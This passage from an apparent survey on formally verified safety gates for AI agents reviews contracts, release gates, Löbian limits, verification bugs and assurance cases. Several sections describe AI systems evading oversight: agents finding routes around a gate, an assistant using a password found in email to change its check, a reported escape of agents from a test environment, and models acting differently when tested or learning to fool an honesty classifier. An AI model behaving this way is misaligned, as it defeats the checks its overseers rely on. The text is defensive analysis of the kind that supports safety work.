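Agents also change when they install tools or start other agents. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) studies agents that search for security flaws for a client. A contract states which targets an agent may contact, which actions it may take, how much of each resource it may use and who may receive its findings. In the paper's example, the agent may send up to 10,000 read-only web requests to subdomains of example.com and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

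A monitor admits a proposed effect only if that effect obeys the contract, given everything the agent has done so far. David and colleagues proved in Lean, by induction on the number of proposed effects, that the admitted sequence always satisfies the contract. As with the payment gate, the proof does not depend on the model.

A new tool is a harder case, because no general method can determine in advance whether a tool will attempt something forbidden. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, since a tool could simulate an arbitrary program and attempt the forbidden action only if that program halts. The monitor can still deny the forbidden action when the tool attempts it. This depends on complete mediation, so David and colleagues require new tools to run in a sandbox that preserves it.

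They also give a theorem about changes to the system's architecture, meaning its agents, tools and connections. It has three assumptions:

1. The initial architecture is safe.
2. Every change turns a safe architecture into a safe one.
3. A safe architecture can produce only effects that satisfy the contract.

By induction, the architecture is still safe after any finite number of changes, and the third assumption then implies the contract. David and colleagues call this "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee". This is accurate because a deployment's designers still have to prove the second and third assumptions. In the worked example, "safe" means that a mediation flag is on, and every change leaves it on. In a real system, someone would have to show, for example, that a newly started agent has no network connection that bypasses the monitor.

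The contract may also change. David and colleagues proved that any sequence of effects that satisfies a stricter contract also satisfies the original one. Their proof considers one effect at a time, so it also covers a switch to a stricter contract during a job. This guarantee does not extend to loosening the contract, and someone with the authority to do that has to make the decision.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies the same separation to agents that write their own tools and save copies of themselves. An agent may change what it can ask for, but this must not expand what it may do to existing resources. Restoring a saved copy could otherwise break this rule. If the owner revoked an agent's access to a folder yesterday, the agent could regain it by restoring a copy from last week. The runtime therefore gives a restored agent only the rights that it had when the copy was made and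 still has now. Zhang reports no unauthorized effects in 119 checks, but these were tests of an implementation, not a proof. Zhang also does not claim that the system provides a sandbox as strong as an operating system's kernel.

### Release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) turns the idea into a development process. Before adding a feature, the developers write the tests it must pass, and every release must also pass all earlier tests. Soni applied the process to Antahkarana, a runtime for agents that keep learning.

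One of its rules is that the system may make its own policy stricter but only a person may make it looser. The part that proposes improvements can write only changes to policy rules, so it cannot propose changes to the tests or to the code that judges its proposals. In one demonstration, it proposed lowering the risk score at which the system notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59, and the system adopted the change automatically. Letting the system only tighten its policy preserves safety for the same reason a stricter contract does, but it threatens progress. If nobody ever approves a looser rule, repeated tightening could leave the agent with no permitted actions.

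Soni checked the core of the system by examining all 291 reachable states of a small model. In every state, an action took effect only with a token that the gate had issued for it. To test the checker, Soni gave it deliberately broken models, and it found a way round the gate in four steps. The test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests over the following six releases, and the core invariants passed in each one.

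This is weaker evidence of durability than it appears. If the model of the core stays the same, checking it again must give the same answer, whatever the new code does. Replaying execution records through the model links it to the code, but the million records Soni reports were synthetic. Soni, the paper's only author, built the system and wrote its tests, and acknowledges that all the results are self-graded.

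A later release lets the system improve its abilities as well as its policy. The system adopts a change only after a verified gain in accuracy. Soni checked all 72 possible inputs to this decision, which establishes that the system follows the rule. In a run with a small model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 per cent, and the system rejected a change that made the model more confident but not more accurate. Any claim that the new version is better or safer on other tasks depends on the test questions, which provide only behavioural evidence.

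### Keeping the check out of reach

In Soni's design, the component that proposes changes cannot edit the check. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no other arrangement can give an unconditional guarantee. They consider a program that can read and rewrite all of its own source. Such a program can rewrite any safety rule in that source, as well as any code meant to veto the edit. They conclude that a boundary outside the program's write access has to enforce the rule.

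Zhang and colleagues claim that every program of this kind can reach every possible source text through some sequence of edits. This theorem is too strong as stated, because in their definitions the current program's own editing rule determines the next version. A program whose rule always returns the source unchanged never reaches another text, so its safety rule survives. The proof avoids this case by substituting an editing rule that tries every text in turn, so it shows only that some possible edit could change the safety rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that a program's evaluator can limit which edits the program makes.

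When a learned component chooses the edits, a structural guarantee has to hold for any edit the component could propose, just as containment verification covers any action. If the component can write to the check, one possible edit deletes it, so "the check is in place" is not an inductive invariant. Putting the check where the component cannot write to it removes that edit from the possible transitions.

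This is Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. An operating system can meet it for the payment gate by running the gate as a separate process whose files the assistant cannot change. Someone must still be able to update the gate, so the trusted base includes that person and their password. If the assistant finds the password in an email, it could use it to change the gate.

### The Gödel machine and the Löbian obstacle

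Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design in which a program may rewrite all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its safeguard is that it needs a proof before each rewrite. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine starts with three parts:

- a program that works on its ordinary tasks
- axioms that describe its hardware, its initial state, its environment and its rewards
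- a search program that looks for proofs from those axioms

The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved a statement of the form

expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it does not switch now

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the option of making a better change later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The result depends on true axioms and a well-chosen reward. If the axioms state that an icy road is dry, the machine can validly prove that a dangerous change is an improvement. It also optimizes only the reward, so it respects a safety property only if the reward or the axioms account for it.

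Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs do, so no program can decide for every possible rewrite whether it is an improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this problem by rejecting every rewrite that it has not proved to be an improvement, even if the rewrite would help. Recent systems with similar names, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test rewrites on benchmarks instead, so they do not have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

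Another difficulty arises when a program has to trust a successor that uses the same proof system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system T proves that an action is safe, and it wants to replace itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement on general grounds, it would want to prove, for every action a,

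if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe

Löb's theorem states that if a proof system T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Suppose T proves the general claim the agent needs, which is that for every action a, if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe. By the theorem, T then proves that every action is safe. If even one action is unsafe, T has proved something false, so a proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove the general claim.

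The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own replacement. Zhang and colleagues mention a partial workaround that uses probabilities instead of certainty.

A fixed external checker avoids the obstacle in most cases. If every new version must submit its proofs to the same copy of Lean, no version has to certify that Lean is sound. People assume that it is, as part of the trusted base. A faster checker can even replace the old one if someone proves that it accepts only proofs the old one would accept. That proof compares two programs, so it doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. The obstacle returns only when the new checker uses stronger rules.

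### A claimed limit on classifiers

Many practical gates for updates classify a new version as safe or unsafe by measuring some of its features, such as its test scores, without looking for a proof. The preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that such a gate cannot keep a self-improving system both safe and useful in the long run.

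Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first condition limits the expected number of unsafe updates that get through. The second excludes a gate that in effect stops accepting anything.

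Safe and unsafe updates sometimes have the same features. To accept fewer unsafe updates, the gate must therefore also reject more safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to express this:

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve in each group, and the curves are one standard deviation apart. Then C can be about 2.7 and β can be 2/3. If the gate reduces its risk as 1/n², TPRₙ is at most 2.7/n^(4/3). These limits add up to less than 10, so the gate accepts fewer than ten safe updates on average, however long it runs.

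The impossibility result covers risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that it fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n · ln² n), for which a classifier may satisfy both conditions. For this reason, the preprint also gives a limit for any finite number of updates. With N updates, total risk B and bell curves Δ standard deviations apart, the sum of the true positive rates is at most

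N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a million updates, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation is:

1. The risk per update is 1/1,000,000, and Φ⁻¹ of this is −4.75.
2. Adding the separation gives −3.75.
3. Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the gate accepts about 87 of a million safe updates.

Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe update. The 500,000 corresponds to an acceptance rate of one half, so it is not a general result about verifiers. The rates in the preprint's own demonstrations were 0.286 and 0.352. The 87 depends just as much on the chosen separation, and Scrivens's formula gives different results for other separations.

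| Separation between safe and unsafe updates | Safe updates accepted in a million, at total risk 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

The classifier would match the verifier if its features separated the groups by about 4.75 standard deviations. Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical systems, where a classifier would be almost useless. These measurements cover only the features chosen for those systems, and a gate could use others.

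### Proof or better information

Scrivens's verifier starts from parameters θ₀ that somebody has shown to be safe, with a safety margin m. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, this time for changes to the parameters instead of the inputs. The verifier accepts new parameters θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m / L

The behaviour can then change by less than m, so every accepted θ is safe.

The comparison gives the classifier only summary features but gives the verifier the parameters. Suppose a system has one parameter θ and is safe when θ lies between −2 and 2. If safe and unsafe systems are each equally likely to have a positive or negative θ, a classifier given only the sign of θ can't do better than chance. A verifier given θ can accept every value between −1 and 1 without accepting an unsafe system, but a classifier given the size of θ can apply the same rule.

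The same is true of Scrivens's verifier, which uses a single number, the distance from θ to θ₀. A classifier could receive that distance as its only feature. No unsafe parameters lie within m/L of θ₀, so below that distance safe and unsafe parameters don't overlap, and the impossibility theorem does not apply. The verifier is itself a binary decision rule, although Scrivens writes that the bound constrains any such rule. The gates' numbers therefore differ because the gates receive different information.

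A trained classifier might choose the same cut-off, but only the calculation with m and L proves that this cut-off never admits an unsafe update, provided that both numbers are correct. The preprint also shows that gates relying on a few uninformative scores reject nearly everything under a strict limit on total risk.

Another weakness of the 500,000 figure is that all the accepted parameters lie in one ball around θ₀, so the count can grow forever while the system stays within m/L of where it started. Ordinary training eventually leaves the ball. Scrivens calculates that only about two training steps fit inside it for a language model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B. After that, someone has to show that a new starting point is safe. Scrivens cites a companion paper on linking several balls in this way.

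### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Updates could change only an added set of 147,456 parameters. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after initial training. This tests whether the model still works, and a model that passes can still write malware.

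All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe by this definition, and the acceptance rate for safe updates was 0.352. The claim of no false acceptances is conditional on the value of L, which Scrivens estimated from random probes and multiplied by five instead of proving a bound. Fifty successes on their own rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

The formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, from a margin m of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Outside this smaller ball, 8 of 100 changes were unsafe, all more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. If any of the eight lay within 97 of the centre, the estimate of L is too low for the full range, although it could still be valid inside the smaller ball. Scrivens reports unconditional results only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters, where the bound on L comes from analysis.

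### Seldonian algorithms

A gate can also accept a small, known probability of error at each update. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a permitted error probability δ. A learning algorithm a that receives data D is Seldonian if

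Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical algorithm of this kind trains a candidate on one part of its data and uses the rest to calculate an upper limit on g. If the limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the candidate.

Suppose the user permits a failure rate of 1 per cent and sets δ to 5 per cent. A candidate that fails in 4 of 1,000 independent trials passes, because the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.91 per cent. With 5 failures the limit is 1.05 per cent, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. This decision does not depend on how the candidate was trained, but it is reliable only if the trials resemble real use.

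When a system keeps updating, the error probabilities add up. A hundred unsafe candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, would lead to five unsafe updates on average. The user can reduce δ at each update, but this requires more trials.

A gate can accept more safe updates than Scrivens's ceiling suggests. Suppose it accepts an update only if the update passes 1,375 fresh trials without a failure. An update that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has less than one chance in a million of passing, so a million updates stay within Scrivens's total risk of 1. If all the safe updates have a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the gate accepts about 87 per cent of them. This does not contradict Scrivens's theorem, because the trials separate good updates from bad ones much better than a feature with a separation of 1. However, testing a million updates this way takes about 1.4 billion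 trials.

Each candidate needs fresh trials because an algorithm that sees the results and tries again can learn to pass those particular trials. Fresh trials do not help if the learned component can recognize when it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

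## Where a proved system can still fail in deployment

Suppose b ≥ p is the right policy for the payment account and its proof is correct. The balance can still fall below zero if the running system differs from the one in the proof. The payment gate's trusted base has five layers, and an error in any of them can cause this failure.

| Layer | What must be true for the payment gate |
|---|---|
| Translation from model to code | The program takes the steps that the model describes, and the code around it passes requests on unchanged |
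| Proof checker and compiler | The checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler preserves the program's meaning |
| Operating system | No other program can change the gate's code or its record of b and p |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as specified |
| Complete mediation | No money leaves the account except through the gate |

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several servers, which must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The protocols that keep them consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They reviewed the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a tool that duplicates or reorders network messages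 and makes disk operations fail.

| System | Lines of code | Protocol bugs | Bugs in the shim layer | Specification bugs | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In one of Verdi's bugs, the server separated commands at every line break, including those inside a user's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. If the code that forwards admitted payments to the bank had this flaw, a line break in a payee's name could add a payment that the gate never checked.

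In another Verdi bug, code that a tool had generated from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

IronFleet's build tool had a more serious fault, which was that it stopped reading the verifier's output too early. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported success and built the program anyway. It would have approved a program containing the assertion "false". A simple test that gives the tools a false statement and checks that they reject it catches this kind of fault. Fonseca and colleagues included such tests in a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

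The study found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of searching. In a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, it found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. It warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The sample also shows how little a protocol proof covers, since protocol bugs made up only about 2 per cent of the 555 bugs, while 70 per cent of the bugs were in storage and management tools.

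Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. An error in verified code survives only if a second error, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. In the shim layer, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. Their study covers only three systems and concentrates on source code and specifications, so it may underrepresent bugs elsewhere in the trusted base.

### A dispute about verified cryptography

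Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes HACL*, a cryptographic library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. A compiler turns its verified source into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and 1,800 lines of unverified C connect it to different platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found errors in the unverified C.

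Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a newer library that is only partly verified. He wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. A later revision of the accompanying paper, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal's encryption. The other four were in verified specification and proof code, and included a wrong constant and a false proof.

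Both sides have a commercial or professional interest in the outcome. They agree that unverified code caused most of the trouble, but if Kobeissi's four cases are correct, the verified code had errors too. He found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon Web Services, which managed them with clearer documentation and automatic rechecking of proofs.

The proofs for libcrux are about a translated version of the code. A tool called hax translates the Rust source into F*, a language for proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of mismatch between the source and the translation. Proofs about neural networks have a similar gap when they assume exact arithmetic but the hardware rounds its results.

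### Random tests of compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has exactly one correct output, so if two compilers produce different outputs from the same program, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote usually identifies which one. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

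One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Yang and colleagues found six silent errors in its unverified front end, the part that first processes the source code. One affected this expression, where `1 && x` is either 0 or 1:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The expression is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false. The compiler had chosen the wrong kind of comparison, one that treats negative numbers as very large positive ones. The same error in the payment gate would let a request for −50 pass the test that amounts must be positive, because in 32-bit arithmetic −50 would be treated as 4,294,967,246.

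Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions that broke the limit, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in its verified middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. All the other compilers they tested had errors in those stages. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and the main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of that code. Their test generator, Csmith, did not produce programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so these results do not cover those features.

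### False proofs that Lean accepted

Many of the theorems about agents depend on Lean's kernel, the small program at its core that decides whether each proof is valid.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug that allowed a proof of any statement. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes the developers' account that Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. The developers published a fix an hour after the bug report. Openwall (2026) advised organizations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel.

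Even a second, independent checker may not protect against a bug in the kernel. nanoda, a checker written in another language, did not have this bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that one text function gave different results in Lean's logic and in compiled code. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a text, the result was an empty text in the logic and the whole text in compiled code. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could use this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel was sound. Lean can also list the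 assumptions behind each theorem, and a reader of that list would have noticed the reliance on compiled code.

According to Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. This fits the evidence from Fonseca and colleagues, who found three tool bugs, all outside the core of the verifier. The rarity of prover bugs is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proofs, because a system that tries many proofs until one passes may find a bug in the checker that no honest mathematician would encounter.

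### What the seL4 proofs assume

The payment gate needs an operating system that keeps other programs out of its memory. The best-known verified candidate is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and access to devices. In the original paper, Klein (2009) reported a proof that its C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware are correct. The project now publishes its assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these:

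| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | This code runs whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | They create the initial state from which the induction starts |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Otherwise it may read outdated data |
| The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | The proof checker does not force this list to be complete |
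| No device misuses direct memory access (DMA) | Such a device can overwrite the kernel without going through the processor |
| The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it | The proof describes ideal hardware |
| The model includes every channel that could leak information | The developers know that it omits timing, so the secrecy proof does not cover leaks through timing |

The list is short enough for people to examine item by item, and it can get shorter. On some types of processor, a tool now verifies the compiled program against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

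The assumptions behind seL4's proofs also restrict how people can use the kernel. According to 2013 slides from NICTA, the research organization behind seL4 at the time, the information-flow proof held only with DMA disabled and no device interrupts. If an operator adds a network card that uses DMA, the system may run faster, but the proof no longer applies to it. The seL4 project also warns that some properties are proved only for certain platforms and configurations.

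A hardware fault can make the payment gate overspend without breaking its invariant. Suppose the gate stores the balance of 100 as the binary number 01100100, and a cosmic ray flips the first digit, changing the stored balance to 228. The gate will then admit requests for up to 228, and b ≥ p will hold throughout, but the account contains only 100.

### Routes that bypass the gate

Theorems about gates assume complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the gate. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had formally verified that environment, so the incident shows that the assumption can fail but doesn't refute the theorems.

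Designers have to establish separately that the model used in the proof about the gate includes every way the system can affect the outside world. A capability-safe language or a verified kernel can establish this for the programs on one machine. But once an agent is allowed to contact a service on another machine, the agent's authority includes whatever that service can do.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that accidents in complex systems often result from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified. Engineers miss these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a boundary around the payment assistant and the gate leaves out the bank's telephone service, which might also accept payment instructions.

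### Recording the assumptions

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants collect such assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict version, in which each claim must follow logically from the claims beneath it, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom.

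A case for the payment account might start from the claim "the balance never falls below zero" and divide it into three:

1. The modelled gate preserves b ≥ p.
2. The running gate behaves like the model.
3. Every payment passes through the gate.

The proof supports the first claim. Tests of the shim layer and a check of the compiled program could support the second, and a list of everyone and everything with access to the account could support the third.

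A side-claim states why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Here the side-claim fails. If the bank deducts a monthly fee of 5, the balance can fall below zero even though all three claims are true, because the fee is not a payment. The designer must change the third claim to cover every deduction and make the gate reserve money for fees.

Reviewers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. A finished case must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk.

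| Defeater | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| The assistant could find the account's password in an email | Refuted, if the bank also requires approval on a device the assistant cannot use |
| The bank accepts instructions by telephone | Refuted, once the owner has disabled that service |
| A memory fault could change the recorded balance | Accepted as a residual risk, with a daily comparison against the bank's records |

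Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what was measured from what people want to conclude. For example, a team might search for two weeks and find no other route to the account. The useful conclusion would be that no other route exists, but the search supports it only to the extent that it would probably have found a route if there were one.

A proof about a system does not make the deployed system certain to be safe, so the finished safety case should estimate both how often the system will fail and how confident people can be in that estimate. For example, if each of the five layers independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is about 95 per cent.

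Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. These proposals combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier, which covers three of the eight steps in their outline of traditional safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby consider some of the missing steps the hardest, including hazard analysis and the assurance case. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the software against its requirements, and they attribute all such accidents to faulty requirements or the work that produced them.

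The standard for accepting an argument is that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. This is demanding for ordinary equipment, but it depends on the reviewers' imagination, and a capable model may find a route to failure that they did not consider.

### Gaps that an attacker looks for

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows how different a rare flaw looks to chance and to a deliberate search. In April 2026, its author asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude to attack a verified Lean program that compresses files. The author had removed the proofs so that the agent would not know the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that an unverified part, which reads archive files, could crash the program, and it found a memory error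 in the Lean runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

The runtime added 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requested. On a 64-bit machine, a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero, so a request for the largest possible amount received only 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read far more data into them. This happens for 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible requests. If a million random requests arrived every second, the first failure would take about 24,000 years on average, but someone who reads the code can trigger it on the first attempt.

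Reliability engineers can often tolerate a fault that rare, but its rarity doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the input that triggers it. Redundancy is also weaker against an attacker. Two independent proof checkers seldom err on the same proof by accident, but Kumar's example shows that someone can write one proof to exploit a different bug in each.

AI systems are already finding flaws of this kind. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and it was fixed in July 2026 (Lean, 2026). Defenders benefit from these tools too, as the quick repairs to Lean show. But they have to find and close every route past a gate, because an agent trying to get past it needs only one.

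An assurance case can record the strongest attack that a system must withstand, which engineers call the design basis threat. For an agent, this threat has to include the model's own abilities. If the payment assistant's owner replaces its model with a more capable one, the evidence that the assistant cannot find a way around the gate may be out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection for this reason. For example, if the bank also refuses any deduction larger than the balance, the account stays at or above zero even when a payment bypasses the gate.

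## Properties that no rule on transitions captures

The payment proof works because its safety goal, "the balance is at least 0", concerns a number that the gate stores. Some other properties that people want from AI systems are harder to express as conditions on what the gate stores.

| Goal | What a gate would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Never spend more than the balance | The balance and the pending payments |
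| Read only the files in one folder | The resolved path of each file |
| Never hit a pedestrian | Where people are, and how they and the car could move |
| Behave the same in tests as in real use | What the system would have done in another run |
| Never lie to the user | What a message means and what the model believes |
| Never manipulate the user | How a message would change the user's mind, and whether that influence is fair |

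Spending limits and file access are ordinary invariants, because the gate can read everything it needs to check them. The goal of not hitting pedestrians also depends on perception, and nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels show a person. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by stating the goal for the whole system. For example, "the car never touches a solid object" needs no definition of a pedestrian, although the sensors still have to detect the object.

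Goals about language are harder to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but extracting beliefs from a neural network is difficult. Lying raises similar problems. A message can also mislead without containing anything false. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a genuine photo shown out of context.

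A designer can still write the rule "the gate admits only honest messages" and use a learned classifier to identify them. The proof then shows only that the classifier labelled every admitted message "honest". If the classifier catches 95 per cent of dishonest messages in tests, and real messages resemble the test messages, about 50 in every 1,000 dishonest messages will get through. Real messages may differ from the test messages, because an assistant that learns from the classifier's labels can learn to write dishonest messages that the classifier misses.

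### Properties that compare several runs

The requirement to "behave the same in tests as in real use" can be defined exactly, but a gate that observes one run at a time can't enforce it. Suppose three assistants each receive a request to make a fraudulent payment.

| Assistant | In a test | In real use | Behaves the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| B | Pays | Pays | Yes |
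| C | Refuses | Pays | No |

C's run in a test is identical to A's, and its run in real use is identical to B's. Any rule that applies to each run separately and permits everything A and B do must therefore permit everything C does.

Clarkson and Schneider call properties of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property P is a set of executions, and a system whose executions form the set T has the property if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of executions, and the system has it if T ∈ H. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all executions, because one slow execution doesn't show that the average is too high.

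Some hyperproperties become invariants if a proof considers two runs side by side. The state is then a pair of states, one from the test and one from real use, and the invariant is that both runs have produced the same outputs so far. This works well for ordinary code, but the proofs about gates allowed the learned component to do anything, including behave differently in the two runs.

The designer therefore has to withhold from the model whatever differs between the runs, as TACIT withholds secrets from an agent. A model given identical inputs and the same random draws behaves identically. Hiding a password is fairly easy, but hiding every sign of a test is much harder, since a model might detect the test from a payee's name that looks invented.

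### Rice's theorem

A program's behaviour here means the function it computes from inputs to outputs, with no output where the program runs forever. A property of behaviours is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that, for any nontrivial property, no procedure can correctly decide whether each program has it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the halting problem. To apply it to payments, let the property be "never approves a payment larger than the balance". Take any program X and any input w, and build a gate that handles each request as follows:

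1. Run X on w.
2. If X finishes, approve the request, whatever the amount.

If X runs forever on w, this gate never approves anything, so it has the property. If X finishes, the gate approves everything, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could classify every such gate could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on a given input, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

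The theorem still allows several approaches. A checker may answer "don't know", and a person may prove that one particular gate is safe. A designer can also restrict programs to a form that guarantees the property. For example, if every approval comes directly after a test that the amount is no larger than the balance, the program has the property whatever else it computes. Type checkers work this way.

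### Aligned machines from approved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They argue that alignment should follow from a system's architecture, because no general method can establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes how to build such a system.

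The construction starts with a judge J(i, o), a program that returns "true" if o is an acceptable output for the input i. A filter then surrounds the model M:

output = M(i) if J(i, M(i)) is true, and o⁺ otherwise

Here o⁺ is a stock output that the judge approves. The filtered system satisfies J for every input, however M behaves. The judge can check an output only if the model finishes, so Melo and colleagues limit how many steps it may take. They also describe how to build larger systems that have a given property, by starting with parts that have it and combining them only through operations that preserve it.

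Given a judge, the proof takes one line, and it would also work for a judge that approves any text under 500 words. Nearly all of the difficulty is therefore in writing the judge. Melo and colleagues assume this can be done, and acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. In their example, a filter keeps an image classifier's confidence between 0 and 1. The output is then always a valid probability, but the classifier may still be 99 per cent confident that a dog is a cat.

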